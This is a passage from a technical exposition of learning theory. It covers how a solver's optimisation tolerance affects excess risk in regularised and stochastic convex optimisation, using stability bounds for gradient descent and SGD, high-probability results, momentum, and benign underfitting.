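With the penalty, the sample size doesn't depend on d. By the stability bound, 32L²R²/ε² examples, or 320,000 in this case, keep the expected statistical error within ε/4. The covering-number theorem would require about 100 million for d = 10 and over 9 billion for d = 1,000. Much of that difference comes from the covering argument. Avetisyan and colleagues report a 2024 theorem by Carmon and colleagues under which ERM without a penalty needs only about d/ε + 1/ε² examples, up to logarithms, for L = R = 1. That theorem also allows a solver tolerance proportional to ε. The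 penalty is therefore most useful when d is much larger than 1/ε, but it requires a far more accurate solver.

### An unseen coordinate

Perhaps a better proof could replace √ρ by ρ. Avetisyan and colleagues give an example that rules this out, at least for arbitrary near-minimisers. Each example is a vector α of d fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. Write α⊙w for the vector w with every coordinate set to zero where α has a 0. The loss is

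ℓ(w; α) = a‖α⊙w‖ + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

on the ball of radius a/λ. It is λ-strongly convex and 2a-Lipschitz. Every loss has its minimum at w = 0, so ŵ = w* = 0 on every sample, and an exact solver makes no error at all.

Now suppose that coordinate j is 0 in all n training examples. Move a distance t from zero along that coordinate. The first term of the loss stays at zero on every training example, so the training loss rises only by (λ/2)t². A new example has α_j = 1 half the time, so the population risk rises by at/2 + (λ/2)t². At t = √(2ρ/λ), the training shortfall is exactly ρ, and the excess risk is

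a√(ρ/(2λ)) + ρ.

With a = 1, λ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.0001, the distance is 0.045 and the excess risk is about 0.022, or 225 times the shortfall. Reducing ρ to 0.000001 lowers the excess risk to 0.0022 but raises the ratio to more than 2,200. In the first case, the general bound L√(2ρ/λ) with L = 2 gives 0.089, only about four times the actual excess risk.

The same loss shows that the cubic tolerance for ridge regularisation has the right order. If a‖α⊙w‖ is the original loss and the quadratic term is the penalty, with λ = ε/R², the near-minimiser's excess risk in the original loss is a√(ρ/(2λ)). Keeping this at most ε requires ρ ≤ 2ε³/(a²R²), which is 2 × 10⁻⁶ for a = R = 1 and ε = 0.01. The sufficient tolerance of 8 × 10⁻⁹ is 256 times smaller, so the constant could be improved, but not the power of ε.

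A solver can easily end up at such a point. In gradient descent, the training examples contribute nothing to coordinate j of the gradient, whatever the other weights are, so only the penalty changes w_j, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ at each step. This makes coordinate j the solver's slowest direction. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, a weight that starts at 1 takes about 309 steps to fall to 0.045.

The example does need an enormous dimension. The probability that some coordinate is 0 throughout the sample is 1 − (1 − 2^(−n))^d. With only 20 examples, a 95% chance takes about three million coordinates, and each further example doubles that number. Something like this has to be true, because uniform convergence also applies to strongly convex losses. They satisfy the Bernstein condition with B = 2L²/λ, so the localised bound from the fixed-point argument holds as well. Ignoring logarithms and constants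 on the statistical terms, two bounds are available for every near-minimiser:

- L√(2ρ/λ) + L²/(λn), which does not involve d;
- 2ρ + L²d/(λn), in which the shortfall enters linearly.

When n is much larger than d, the second bound is often better. The square root matters when d is so large that the second bound is useless. In the example, uniform convergence fails badly. With a = 1 and λ = 0.1, the point at distance 10 along an unseen coordinate has training loss 5 and population risk 10, even though ERM solves the problem perfectly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that a stochastic convex problem can be learnable without uniform convergence.

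### Smooth risks with an interior minimum

The unseen coordinate is harmful because the population risk has a kink at w*, so it rises with slope a/2 as soon as w moves away from w*. A smooth risk has zero gradient at an interior minimum, so its slope near that minimum must be small.

To make this precise, suppose that F is convex and β-smooth on the whole space and that ∇F(w*) = 0. From any point w, a downhill step of length ‖∇F(w)‖/β lowers F by at least ‖∇F(w)‖²/(2β). Since F cannot fall below F(w*), its slope satisfies

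‖∇F(w)‖² ≤ 2β [F(w) − F(w*)].

Let E = F(ŵ) − F(w*) be the estimation error and D the distance from ŵ to w̃. Smoothness says that F lies below a parabola that touches it at ŵ, so

F(w̃) − F(w*) ≤ E + ‖∇F(ŵ)‖D + (β/2)D²

≤ E + √(2βE) D + (β/2)D²

= (√E + D√(β/2))².

Strong convexity of the training loss gives D ≤ √(2ρ/λ). With the condition number κ = β/λ, the result is

F(w̃) − F(w*) ≤ (√E + √(κρ))² ≤ 2E + 2κρ.

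For mean estimation κ = 1, and with E = ρ = 0.005 the first bound is 0.02, exactly the excess risk of the worst near-minimiser in that example. The cross term 2√(Eκρ) still contains √ρ, but it is multiplied by √E. A solver with ρ = E/κ therefore has at most four times the excess risk of an exact one.

For λ = 0.1, β = 1, E = 0.002 and ρ = 0.0001, the smooth bound is 0.0058, compared with 0.0467 from the earlier Lipschitz argument with L = 1.

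Wang and Srebro (2017), in *Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization with Large Minibatches*, prove a version that doesn't need a Lipschitz loss. They replace L by a bound V² on the variance of the gradient on a single example. If n is at least 2κ, the expected excess risk of a near-minimiser is at most

16V²/(λn) + 2κρ.

The bound for the exact minimiser is 8V²/(λn), so the optimisation error again enters linearly, with a factor of 2κ. The individual losses may be slightly non-convex, as long as adding a penalty makes the penalised loss λ-strongly convex.

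The condition ∇F(w*) = 0 is essential. Suppose w must lie between 0 and 1 and the loss is zw + (λ/2)w², where z is 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. This loss is smooth, with κ = 1, and its minimum is always at the boundary point w = 0. In 37% of samples of size 100, every z is 0, and the training loss is just (λ/2)w². With λ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.0001, a near-minimiser can then be at w = 0.045, where the excess risk is 0.00055. The formula for an interior minimum would have given 0.0001, because E = 0. The excess risk is larger because F has a slope of 0.01 at the boundary, which brings back a term proportional to √ρ.

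### Losses with a linear score

There is a second way to recover a linear price, and it allows kinks. Most classical prediction methods compute a score w·φ(z), where φ(z) is a vector of features, and the loss depends on w only through this score and a penalty:

ℓ(w; z) = g(w·φ(z); z) + Ω(w).

Ridge-penalised logistic regression and the support vector machine (SVM) both have this form. The SVM is a classifier that combines a ridge penalty with the hinge loss, which is zero for examples on the correct side of the decision boundary by a sufficient margin and increases linearly otherwise. Let L be the largest slope of g in the score times the largest length of φ(z), so that the data-dependent part of the loss is L-Lipschitz in w.

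For this class, Sridharan, Srebro and Shalev-Shwartz (2008), in *Fast Rates for Regularized Objectives*, prove the following. If F is λ-strongly convex, then for any c > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ, every w in the allowed set satisfies

F(w) − F(w*) ≤ (1 + c) [F_n(w) − F_n(ŵ)] + 8(1 + 1/c) L² (32 + log(1/δ))/(λn).

A near-minimiser therefore has excess risk at most (1 + c)ρ plus a term of order 1/n that does not depend on d, even if the allowed set is unbounded. Choosing c = 1 gives the same factor 2 on ρ as under the Bernstein condition, and a smaller c again enlarges the statistical term.

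The proof localises, as in the fixed-point argument, but strong convexity now does two jobs:

1. The penalty is the same on every example, so it cancels from the difference between population and empirical risk. Only the loss on the score fluctuates.
2. If the excess risk of w is at most r, then w lies within √(2r/λ) of w*. This limits how much the loss on any one example can differ from the loss at w*.
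3. It also limits the Rademacher complexity. With random signs s_i, the largest value of (1/n)Σ s_i v·φ(z_i) over vectors v of length at most t is t times the length of a single averaged vector. Random signs make that length about 1/√n for features of length 1, whatever the dimension. The local complexity is therefore at most L√(2r/(λn)).
4. Setting this equal to r gives a fixed point of order L²/(λn). To cover parameters with larger excess risk in the same inequality, the authors sort them into shells, each with four times the excess risk of the last, and scale the loss differences down by the matching power of four.

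The third step uses strong convexity instead of a bound on d. Sridharan and colleagues point out that earlier fast-rate results used curvature only to bound the variance and still needed a separate limit on the complexity of the class.

The theorem doesn't cover the loss a‖α⊙w‖ because this loss depends on the length of the whole vector of coordinates that α keeps, rather than on a single score. Each unseen coordinate is a separate direction in which the empirical risk can differ from the true risk. Using the score α·w instead would not reproduce the problem with a fixed L, since α has length about √(d/2) and the Lipschitz constant would grow with the dimension. A feature vector of bounded length can't put substantial weight on a huge number of coordinates at once.

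The theorem's constants are large, so it is informative mainly for large samples. With L = 1, λ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and c = 1, the statistical term is 0.56 at n = 10,000. This is far above the 0.002 from stability, although stability bounds only an average and the theorem holds with 95% probability. At n = 10 million the statistical term falls to 0.00056, and for ρ = 0.0001 the whole bound is 0.00076. The Lipschitz transfer at the same ρ still gives about 0.045, because more data does not reduce the distance between w̃ and ŵ.

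These two linear results change the tolerance for a ridge penalty with λ = ε/R². In the smooth case with w unconstrained, the condition number κ is 1 + βR²/ε. A tolerance of ε/(8κ) keeps the solver's contribution within ε/4, provided the estimation error of the penalised problem is at most ε/8. With a linear score, a tolerance of ρ = ε/8 gives the same bound. The table uses ε = 0.01 and L = R = β = 1.

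| Convex loss before the penalty | Order of ρ | Sufficient ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz only | ε³/(L²R²) | 0.000000008 |
| Smooth, with w unconstrained | ε²/(βR²) | 0.000012 |
| Lipschitz in a linear score | ε | 0.00125 |

For SVMs, Sridharan and colleagues extend the calculation to bound the expected hinge loss without the penalty. For any fixed predictor v, with features of length at most 1 and λ proportional to 1/(‖v‖√n), a near-minimiser with ρ of order 1/(λn) has an expected loss that exceeds v's by at most order ‖v‖√(log(1/δ)/n). The same calculation would give a rate of only n^(−1/3) if it started from the ordinary 1/√n bound on the penalised risk.

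The fast rate of 1/n applies to the penalised risk, and the prediction loss can converge more slowly. In a synthetic experiment with 300 inputs and λ fixed at 0.8, the excess penalised risk fell roughly as 1/n, while the excess hinge loss fell roughly as 1/√n. The minimiser of the penalised risk generally does not minimise the hinge loss, so the hinge loss has a nonzero slope there. An error of order 1/√n in the parameter therefore changes the hinge loss by the same order, but changes the penalised risk only by order 1/n.

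### Guarantees with high probability

The stability bound 2L²/(λn) holds only on average over samples, but someone with a single sample would like a bound that fails with probability at most δ. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its mean, gives 2L²/(λnδ), which for δ = 0.001 is a thousand times the average bound. A concentration argument should replace 1/δ by log(1/δ), but finding one that needed no further assumptions took more than a decade.

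Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)*, came within a logarithm by combining stability with the Bernstein condition. For strongly convex Lipschitz losses, their bound for a near-minimiser is of order

ρ + [L²/(λn) + L√(ρ/λ)] log n log(1/δ).

The logarithms also multiply the solver's term. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 their product is about 28, and offsetting it would take a tolerance 760 times smaller. Avetisyan and colleagues avoid this without any new probability theory. They apply the high-probability bound only to the exact minimiser, then add L√(2ρ/λ), a bound that holds for every sample and so needs no confidence factor.

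In November 2026, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, removed the remaining log n. With probability at least 1 − δ, every near-minimiser satisfies

F(w̃) − F(w*) ≤ 1310 L² log(e²/δ)/(λn) + L√(2ρ/λ).

Going from δ = 0.05 to δ = 0.001 now raises the statistical term by a factor of only 1.8. But the constant is so large that the improvement is mainly in the order of the bound. With L = 1, λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it takes about 6.5 million examples to bring this term down to 0.01, and the paper does not claim a smaller constant than in the earlier bound.

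Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen also weaken strong convexity to quadratic growth. Let M be the set of exact minimisers of F_n. The condition is that, with the same λ for every possible sample,

F_n(w) − F_n(ŵ) ≥ (λ/2) × (distance from w to M)².

The set of minimisers M may contain many points. For example, if a loss depends on two weights only through their sum, its minimisers form a line. The training loss is constant along this line but can still grow quadratically with distance from it. A rule that picks one minimiser ŵ may move it a long way along the line when a training example changes, so ŵ itself is not stable.

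The proof tracks the set of minimisers instead of a single minimiser. Let F_n′ be the training loss F_n with one example changed. Let u minimise F_n, and let v be the minimiser of F_n′ closest to u, at distance D. Since u is at least as good as v on F_n, its loss on F_n′ exceeds v's by at most 2LD/n. By quadratic growth, this difference is also at least (λ/2)D². So D ≤ 4L/(λn), and u's loss on the changed sample exceeds the minimum by at most 8L²/(λn²). The proof uses these two bounds to control how the minimum training loss varies with the data, which doesn't require choosing a minimiser.

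Requiring one λ for every sample is a strong condition. In least squares, if a rare feature appears only once in a sample of size n, the empirical risk has curvature of order 1/n in that direction. A common λ can then be at most of order 1/n, so L²/(λn) does not shrink as n grows. Assuming growth only for the population risk does not remove the dependence on the dimension d. Under that assumption, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Rates of ERM and Stochastic Approximation*, obtain a rate of order (d log n + log(1/δ))/n for the exact ERM and note that the dependence on d is generally unavoidable.

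Removing log n does not change how accurate the solver must be. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen consider a projected subgradient method, a version of gradient descent that works for losses with kinks, and average its iterates, giving later ones more weight. After T steps, the optimisation error of this average is at most 2L²/(λ(T + 1)). The added risk scales with the square root of this error and is of order L²/(λ√T), so matching the statistical rate of 1/n takes about n² steps. For 10,000 examples, that is 100 million steps.

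A stable solver does better. Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and M, that the Bernstein condition holds with constant B, and that the solver is deterministic and its own output has stability γ. In that case, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its excess risk is at most

2ρ + [168γ + (8M + 4B)/n] log(e²/δ).

The shortfall enters the bound linearly, without assuming smoothness or a linear score, but γ is hard to bound. If we know only that both outputs are near-minimisers, each can be √(2ρ/λ) from its exact minimiser, and the best we can say is γ ≤ 2L²/(λn) + 2L√(2ρ/λ), which again depends on √ρ. Proving a smaller γ requires analysing how the particular solver's steps respond to a changed example.

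## Bounds that follow the solver instead of the minimum

If a solver's output has stability γ, its generalisation gap is at most γ on average, by the same exchange of examples as for the exact minimiser. For a randomised solver, γ is an average over its random choices. Since F_n(ŵ) is on average at most F(w*), a solver whose expected shortfall is at most ρ satisfies

E[F(w̃) − F(w*)] ≤ γ + ρ.

The shortfall enters the bound with a factor of 1, and the bound holds however badly other near-minimisers perform. The difficulty is finding γ for a real solver, but for gradient methods it can be derived from the steps. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that some of these methods are stable even if they never reach a minimiser. If SGD uses each example only once, a more direct argument bounds the excess risk without using F_n.

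### Two runs that differ in one example

The step-by-step argument comes from Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*. Take a sample and a copy of it with one example replaced. Start SGD at the same point on both, and let both runs draw the same random positions between 1 and n. Let D_t be the distance between the runs after t steps. Suppose that every loss is convex, β-smooth and L-Lipschitz, and that η ≤ 2/β. At each step there are two cases:

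1. With probability 1 − 1/n, both runs draw the same example and take a step on the same function f. Write p for the difference between the two parameters and q for the difference between the two gradients. The new squared distance is ‖p‖² − 2η p·q + η²‖q‖². For a convex β-smooth function, p·q is at least ‖q‖²/β, so the new squared distance is at most ‖p‖² − η(2/β − η)‖q‖². The runs do not move apart.
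2. With probability 1/n, the runs draw the replaced example. Each moves by at most ηL, so the distance grows by at most 2ηL.

The expected distance therefore grows by at most 2ηL/n per step. After T steps it is at most 2LηT/n, and the loss on any example differs by at most L times that:

γ ≤ 2L²ηT/n.

If the step size varies, the sum of the step sizes replaces ηT. Returning the average of all the iterates roughly halves the bound, because a difference that arises late affects only a few of them. GD, which is deterministic, satisfies the same bound. The gradients of the two training objectives differ by at most 2L/n at any point, so each step adds at most 2ηL/n to the distance between the two runs.

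For GD with β = L = R = 1 and η = 1, Chewi's theorem bounds the shortfall by 1/(2T), while γ is at most 2T/n. With n = 10,000, the two terms move in opposite directions:

| Steps T | Shortfall | Stability γ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 500 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.101 |
| 5,000 | 0.0001 | 1 | 1.0001 |

Under uniform convergence, steps beyond the fiftieth improved the guarantee by at most a constant factor. Here they weaken it, although the true risk doesn't necessarily increase. The bound is smallest when ηT = R√n/(2L), where it equals 2RL/√n in any dimension.

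For the averaged iterates of SGD, Hardt and colleagues add γ ≤ L²ηT/n to a training shortfall of at most R²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2. With the best step size, the total is

(RL/√n) √((n + 2T)/T).

With n = 10,000 and L = R = 1, the bound is 0.0173 after one pass, 0.0145 after ten, and never below 0.0141. Repeated passes don't worsen the bound because the step size η shrinks as T grows, keeping ηT between 58 and 71. As T grows, the shortfall approaches half of the bound. Fitting the training data more closely than ρ = 0.007 would increase the stability term by more than it reduced the shortfall.

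### With curvature, long runs stay stable

If every loss is also λ-strongly convex and η ≤ 1/β, a step on the same function brings the two runs closer, by a factor of at least 1 − ηλ. The expected distance then satisfies

E D_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ηλ) E D_t + 2ηL/n.

The distance stops growing at 2L/(λn), where the contraction balances the second term. So γ ≤ 2L²/(λn) for any number of steps, which is the same bound as for the exact minimiser. The recursion also holds for GD.

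For an L-Lipschitz loss with λ = 0.1, L = 1, n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.0001, the expected excess risk is now at most ρ + 2L²/(λn) = 0.0021. The earlier bound, which used the distance to ŵ, was 0.0467. The condition number no longer multiplies ρ and affects only the number of steps needed to reach ρ.

Mean estimation shows why a run that stops early can be stable. If replacing one example shifts the sample mean by δ, it shifts the parameter after T steps of gradient descent with step size η by (1 − (1 − η)^T)δ. With η = ½ and four steps, the shift is 15δ/16.

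GD is deterministic, so the high-probability theorem of Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen also applies with this γ. For bounded, smooth and strongly convex losses, the excess risk of GD is then at most 2ρ plus a term of order 1/n, with no √ρ term.

SGD usually needs decreasing steps to converge, and a common choice is η = 1/(λt) at step t. The first κ or so steps are too large to bring the runs together, so the proof adds the probability, at most κ/n, that SGD draws the replaced example during those steps. For losses between 0 and 1, this gives γ ≤ (2L² + β)/(λn).

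### Non-convex losses

Without convexity, a step on the same example can push the runs apart by a factor of 1 + ηβ, and with a constant step size these factors compound exponentially. Hardt and colleagues limit the damage in two ways. They let the step size decrease at least as fast as c/t, and they use the fact that the runs are identical until SGD first draws the replaced example. The chance that this happens within the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n. For losses between 0 and 1, this gives

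γ ≤ t₀/n + [2L²/(β(n − 1))] (T/t₀)^(βc).

A longer wait t₀ makes the first term larger but leaves less time for the runs to separate. At the best t₀, the bound is of order T^(βc/(βc+1))/n. For L = β = c = 1 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.028 after one pass and 0.089 after ten. Raising c to 10 makes the bound after ten passes about 5, which is vacuous.

The theorem bounds only the generalisation gap. Steps as small as c/t may leave the training loss high on a non-convex problem, and the theorem doesn't bound how far that loss is above its minimum. The theorem also doesn't extend to GD, because GD uses the replaced example from the first step. Hardt and colleagues could not prove a reasonable stability bound for that case.

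They also measured D_t for neural networks on three image datasets and one text dataset, training pairs of networks with the same random seed on samples that differed in one example. The distance grew more slowly than linearly, even where the theory allows exponential growth. Halving the step size typically halved the generalisation gap. On ImageNet, the networks separated much less when the differing example came late in each pass, as expected from the waiting-time argument.

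### Losses with kinks

The first case of the convex argument fails without smoothness. If both runs take one step on the same function |w| with step size 0.1, parameters at 0.01 and −0.01 move to −0.09 and 0.09, nine times as far apart.

Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, showed that this kind of growth is limited. Consider GD, with D_t again the distance between the runs. At a kink, any slope that keeps the tangent below the graph can serve as the gradient. Expanding the square after one step gives three changes to D_t²:

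- The two gradients differ by at most 2L, which adds at most 4η²L².
- The replaced example changes the gradient by at most 2L/n, which adds at most (4ηL/n)D_t.
- The remaining term compares gradients of the same convex function at two points. Convexity makes it zero or negative.

Let D be the largest distance during the run. Adding up T steps gives D² ≤ 4η²L²T + (4ηLT/n)D, another quadratic inequality, and so

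D ≤ 2ηL√T + 4ηLT/n.

The second term also appears in the smooth case. The first comes from steps that overshoot kinks in the loss. In the worst case, every overshoot is perpendicular to the existing difference, so their squared lengths add and the distance grows like √T.

Multiplying by L and rounding up the constants gives

γ ≤ 4L²(η√T + ηT/n).

The bound also holds for SGD, both with random draws and with repeated passes in a fixed order. Bassily and colleagues found matching examples for GD when d is at least the smaller of T and 1/η², so a better analysis could improve only the constant.

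Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, set this beside the training shortfall of GD, which is of order η + 1/(ηT) for L = R = 1. Ignoring constants, the excess risk is at most

η√T + ηT/n + η + 1/(ηT).

The table gives the step size that minimises this sum for n = 10,000 and several values of T.

| Steps T | Best η | η√T | ηT/n | η + 1/(ηT) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
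| 10⁴ | 0.00099 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.102 | 0.202 |
| 10⁶ | 0.00003 | 0.030 | 0.003 | 0.033 | 0.066 |
| 10⁸ | 0.0000007 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 | 0.0141 | 0.028 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.00000001 | 0.001 | 0.0095 | 0.0105 | 0.021 |

Setting T = n² and η = n^(−3/2), which is close to the third row, gives 10⁸ steps of size 10⁻⁶. Then η√T, ηT/n and 1/(ηT) are each 0.01, the remaining term, η, is negligible, and the sum is 0.03. With the proved constants and the best step size, the bound at T = n² is 4RL/√n, or 0.04. This bound is vacuous for the usual single-pass setting, T = n and η = 1/√n, because η√T is then 1.

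Bringing the sum down to order 1/√n takes at least about n² steps. A small shortfall requires ηT to be at least of order √n, while limited overshooting requires η√T to be at most of order 1/√n. Dividing the first by the second shows that √T must be at least of order n, so T must be at least of order n². Bassily and colleagues show that varying the step size doesn't help.

For n = 10⁴, taking n² steps with full gradients requires n³ = 10¹² single-example gradient computations. SGD requires only n² = 10⁸, or n passes over the data. In practice, SGD may fit the data sooner than the worst case suggests, and training loss is easy to measure. After K passes of SGD with random draws, the expected generalisation gap is at most 4L²η(√(Kn) + K), and one can add the optimisation error actually reached to this bound.

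### Momentum

Many solvers add momentum. Polyak's version keeps a running sum of gradients, m_t = θm_{t−1} + g_t, where g_t is the current gradient and θ lies between 0 and 1, and steps along m_t instead of g_t. Nesterov's version does the same but takes the gradient at a point slightly ahead. Hardt and colleagues left open whether momentum adds stability and suspected that it might speed up training at the expense of generalisation.

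For deterministic methods on quadratic losses, Chen and colleagues bounded the stability of Nesterov's method by 4L²ηT²/n, which grows much faster with T than the bound for GD. But its optimisation error falls like 1/T² instead of 1/T, so the product of the two terms is of order 1/n for both methods. The smallest sum of the two is therefore of order 1/√n in either case, and Nesterov's method reaches it in about n^(1/4) steps instead of √n. Chen and colleagues conjectured that the same stability bound holds for all smooth convex losses. Attia and Koren refuted this with a problem on which the instability grows exponentially with T.

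Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, obtain a positive result for SGD by using a weaker measure of stability, the average squared distance between runs when a fresh example replaces one of the n. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) introduced this measure to avoid assuming bounded gradients. For non-negative, convex and β-smooth losses and a small enough step size, SGD with Polyak's momentum satisfies

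E D_T² ≤ [2(1 + θ)²/(1 − θ)³ + T/((1 − θ)²n)] (8eβη²/n) Σ E F_n(w_t),

where e is Euler's number and the sum runs over the T iterates. No Lipschitz constant appears, because the squared gradient of such a loss is at most 2β times the loss itself. Examples that the model already fits well barely move the parameter, so a run with low training loss is more stable.

At the same step size η, momentum multiplies the bound on the distance by a factor of order 1/(1 − θ)^(3/2), which is about 32 for θ = 0.9. But momentum also accumulates gradients, so a smaller η is appropriate. Lei and colleagues reduce η in proportion to 1 − θ and take T at least of order n/(1 − θ). They then bound the excess risk by order √(F(w*)/n), or by order 1/n if F(w*) is below 1/n. For n = 10,000 and F(w*) = 0.01, √(F(w*)/n) is 0.001, a tenth of 1/√n.

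These risk bounds don't conflict with the exponential example. Attia and Koren consider the worst pair of samples, exact gradients and a θ that approaches 1 during the run, whereas Lei and colleagues' bounds average over samples, use stochastic gradients and keep θ fixed.

### A single pass descends the population risk

Suppose SGD uses z_1 through z_n once each, in order, and then stops. When it computes a gradient on z_t, the current parameter w_t depends only on earlier examples, so the gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of F at w_t. The following derivation, which Avetisyan and colleagues set out in full, does not require smoothness or a bound on d.

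Let u be any allowed parameter and g_t the gradient of the loss on z_t at w_t. If a step leaves the allowed convex set, SGD moves to the nearest allowed point, which cannot increase the distance to u. So

‖w_{t+1} − u‖² ≤ ‖w_t − u‖² − 2η g_t·(w_t − u) + η²L².

By convexity, g_t·(w_t − u) is at least ℓ(w_t; z_t) − ℓ(u; z_t). Rearranging,

ℓ(w_t; z_t) − ℓ(u; z_t) ≤ [‖w_t − u‖² − ‖w_{t+1} − u‖²]/(2η) + ηL²/2.

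When we add up the n steps, all the squared distances cancel except the first and the last. If SGD starts at the centre of a ball of radius R, the average over t of the left-hand side is at most R²/(2ηn) + ηL²/2. The step size η = R/(L√n) makes this bound RL/√n. The sum of these loss differences is the regret with respect to u, and the bound holds for any sequence of examples, random or not.

Randomness enters in the conversion to excess risk. Set u = w*. Because z_t is independent of w_t, the expected value of ℓ(w_t; z_t) is the expected value of F(w_t), and the regret bound becomes a bound on the average of F(w_t) − F(w*). Let w̄ be the average of w_1, …, w_n. By convexity, F(w̄) is at most the average of the F(w_t), so

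E[F(w̄) − F(w*)] ≤ RL/√n.

For n = 10,000 and L = R = 1, this bound is 0.01 after 10,000 steps, each of which takes little compute. It also holds for losses with kinks, for which the bound from the stability argument was 0.04 after 10⁸ steps.

For a guarantee that fails with probability at most δ, we also need to limit how far the observed losses deviate from the risks F(w_t). Each difference has mean zero given the past, so a version of Hoeffding's inequality for such sequences applies. Avetisyan and colleagues obtain the bound (2RL/√n)(1 + √(2 log(1/δ))), using the diameter 2R in place of the distance from the centre. For δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.069.

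With λ-strongly convex losses, the inequality for one step gains a term −(λ/2)‖w_t − u‖². Taking η = 1/(λt) then turns the distance terms into

(λ/2)[(t − 1)‖w_t − u‖² − t‖w_{t+1} − u‖²],

which again cancel from one step to the next and leave nothing positive. What remains is L²/(2λt) at step t. These terms add up to at most L²(1 + log n)/(2λ), so

E[F(w̄) − F(w*)] ≤ L²(1 + log n)/(2λn).

With L = 1, λ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.0051 for the single pass and 0.002 for the exact ERM. For a guarantee with 95% probability (δ = 0.05), the single pass has the smaller bound. Avetisyan and colleagues prove a single-pass bound of L²[1 + log n + 4 log(1/δ)]/(λn), which equals 0.022 here, while the bound of Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen for the exact ERM is about 6.5. Much of this difference may come from the proofs rather than the methods.

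### Benign underfitting

This derivation doesn't involve F_n(w̄). The regret bound limits the loss on each example just before SGD uses it, but not the loss of the final average on those same examples. SGD can undo its fit to an earlier example without any later gradient correcting this.

Koren, Livni and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, constructed a convex problem where this happens on a large scale. Each example is a vector z of zeros and ones, with very few ones. The loss is ‖z⊙w‖, the masked norm from the unseen-coordinate example, plus a second function that steers SGD. Since ones are rare, the population risk is close to zero everywhere in the unit ball. The construction then works as follows:

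1. The dimension is so large that, with high probability, at every step there are coordinates with a 1 in all the examples so far.
2. The second function records these coordinates in extra dimensions of w. It has a kink where several slopes are valid, and the construction selects one that moves w a distance η along a recorded coordinate.
3. This step raises the loss on the earlier examples, which all have a 1 there. The later examples almost certainly have a 0 there, so their gradients don't reverse it.
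4. After n steps, w has about n coordinates of size η and a length of about η√n, which is 1 for η = 1/√n.

The training loss at this point is of constant order, although w = 0 has training loss zero, so the shortfall ρ stays above a positive constant however large n is. A new example has hardly any ones on the affected coordinates, so the population risk remains small, and the excess risk is of order 1/√n. Averaging the iterates doesn't remove the effect. Low training loss is therefore not necessary for good predictions, though it can be part of a sufficient condition.

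The construction needs at least 2^(4n log n) dimensions, which is already more than 10²⁷ for ten examples, so it does not model ordinary training. But it shows that any argument that a single pass predicts well because it fits the training data must assume more than that the losses are convex and Lipschitz.

Either smoothness or a moderate dimension is enough to make F and F_n close at w̄. For smooth losses, the stability bound on their difference is RL/√n for averaged iterates with T = n and η = R/(L√n). If n is much larger than d, uniform convergence makes F and F_n close at every parameter.

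With convex losses, the training loss of the single-pass solution can be far above its population risk but not far below it. Koren and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall of w* is at most 8RL/√n on a set of diameter 2R, in any dimension, so no parameter can fit the sample much better than w* on average. This can fail if the average loss F is convex but the individual losses are not. In a variant of the construction, the training loss is lower than the population risk by a constant, even though SGD still predicts well.

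Strong convexity reduces the effect but does not remove it. With step sizes 1/(λt) and λ at least 1/√n, the shortfall can be of order 1/(λ√n), while the excess risk is of order 1/(λn) up to a logarithmic factor. Reducing the shortfall to order 1/√n would require a ridge penalty of constant size, which would make the predictions poor.

The order in which SGD uses the examples matters. Koren and colleagues also consider n steps in which SGD draws each example at random from the sample, so some appear several times and others never. This version does fit the training data, and its expected excess risk is at most 20RL/√n if the average gives later iterates less weight. Neither of the two earlier arguments covers this version for losses with kinks, because repeated examples break the independence that the single-pass argument requires and the stability bound is vacuous at this step size. The proof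 instead treats the draw at step t as a new example with probability 1 − (t − 1)/n and as a repeat otherwise.

### Assumptions and cost

The bounds on expected excess risk compare as follows for n = 10,000 and L = R = 1. We measure computation by the number of gradients on single examples.

| Method | Convex loss | Cost | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GD, 50 steps | smooth, β = 1 | 500,000 | 0.02 |
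| SGD, ten passes | smooth | 100,000 | 0.0145 |
| SGD, n² random draws | kinks allowed | 100,000,000 | 0.04 |
| SGD, n random draws | kinks allowed | 10,000 | 0.2 |
| SGD, single pass | kinks allowed | 10,000 | 0.01 |

The single pass takes the least computation and has the smallest bound, but its proof holds only while each example is new. From the second pass on, w_t depends on the example SGD is about to use, so the loss on that example is no longer an unbiased estimate of F(w_t). The argument also doesn't apply to GD, which uses the whole sample at every step.

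Stability analysis covers repeated passes over the data, and it lets the user stop at any time and add the measured training shortfall to the bound. But it requires working out how changing one training example affects the particular solver's output. This may need smoothness or very small steps, and for GD on non-convex losses it gives no useful bound. If an off-the-shelf solver reports only its tolerance ρ, neither tool is available, and the guarantee has to cover every near-minimiser.

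## Problems in which every near-minimiser overfits

When the dimension d is comparable to the sample size n, a guarantee that covers every near-minimiser can fail completely. The standard setting for studying such failures is stochastic convex optimisation, where w lies in a ball of radius R and every loss is convex and L-Lipschitz in w but may depend on the example in any way. From here on, L = R = 1. A single pass of SGD has expected excess risk at most 1/√n on every such problem, in any dimension. So if minimising the training loss fails on one of these problems, the failure is not due to a shortage of data.

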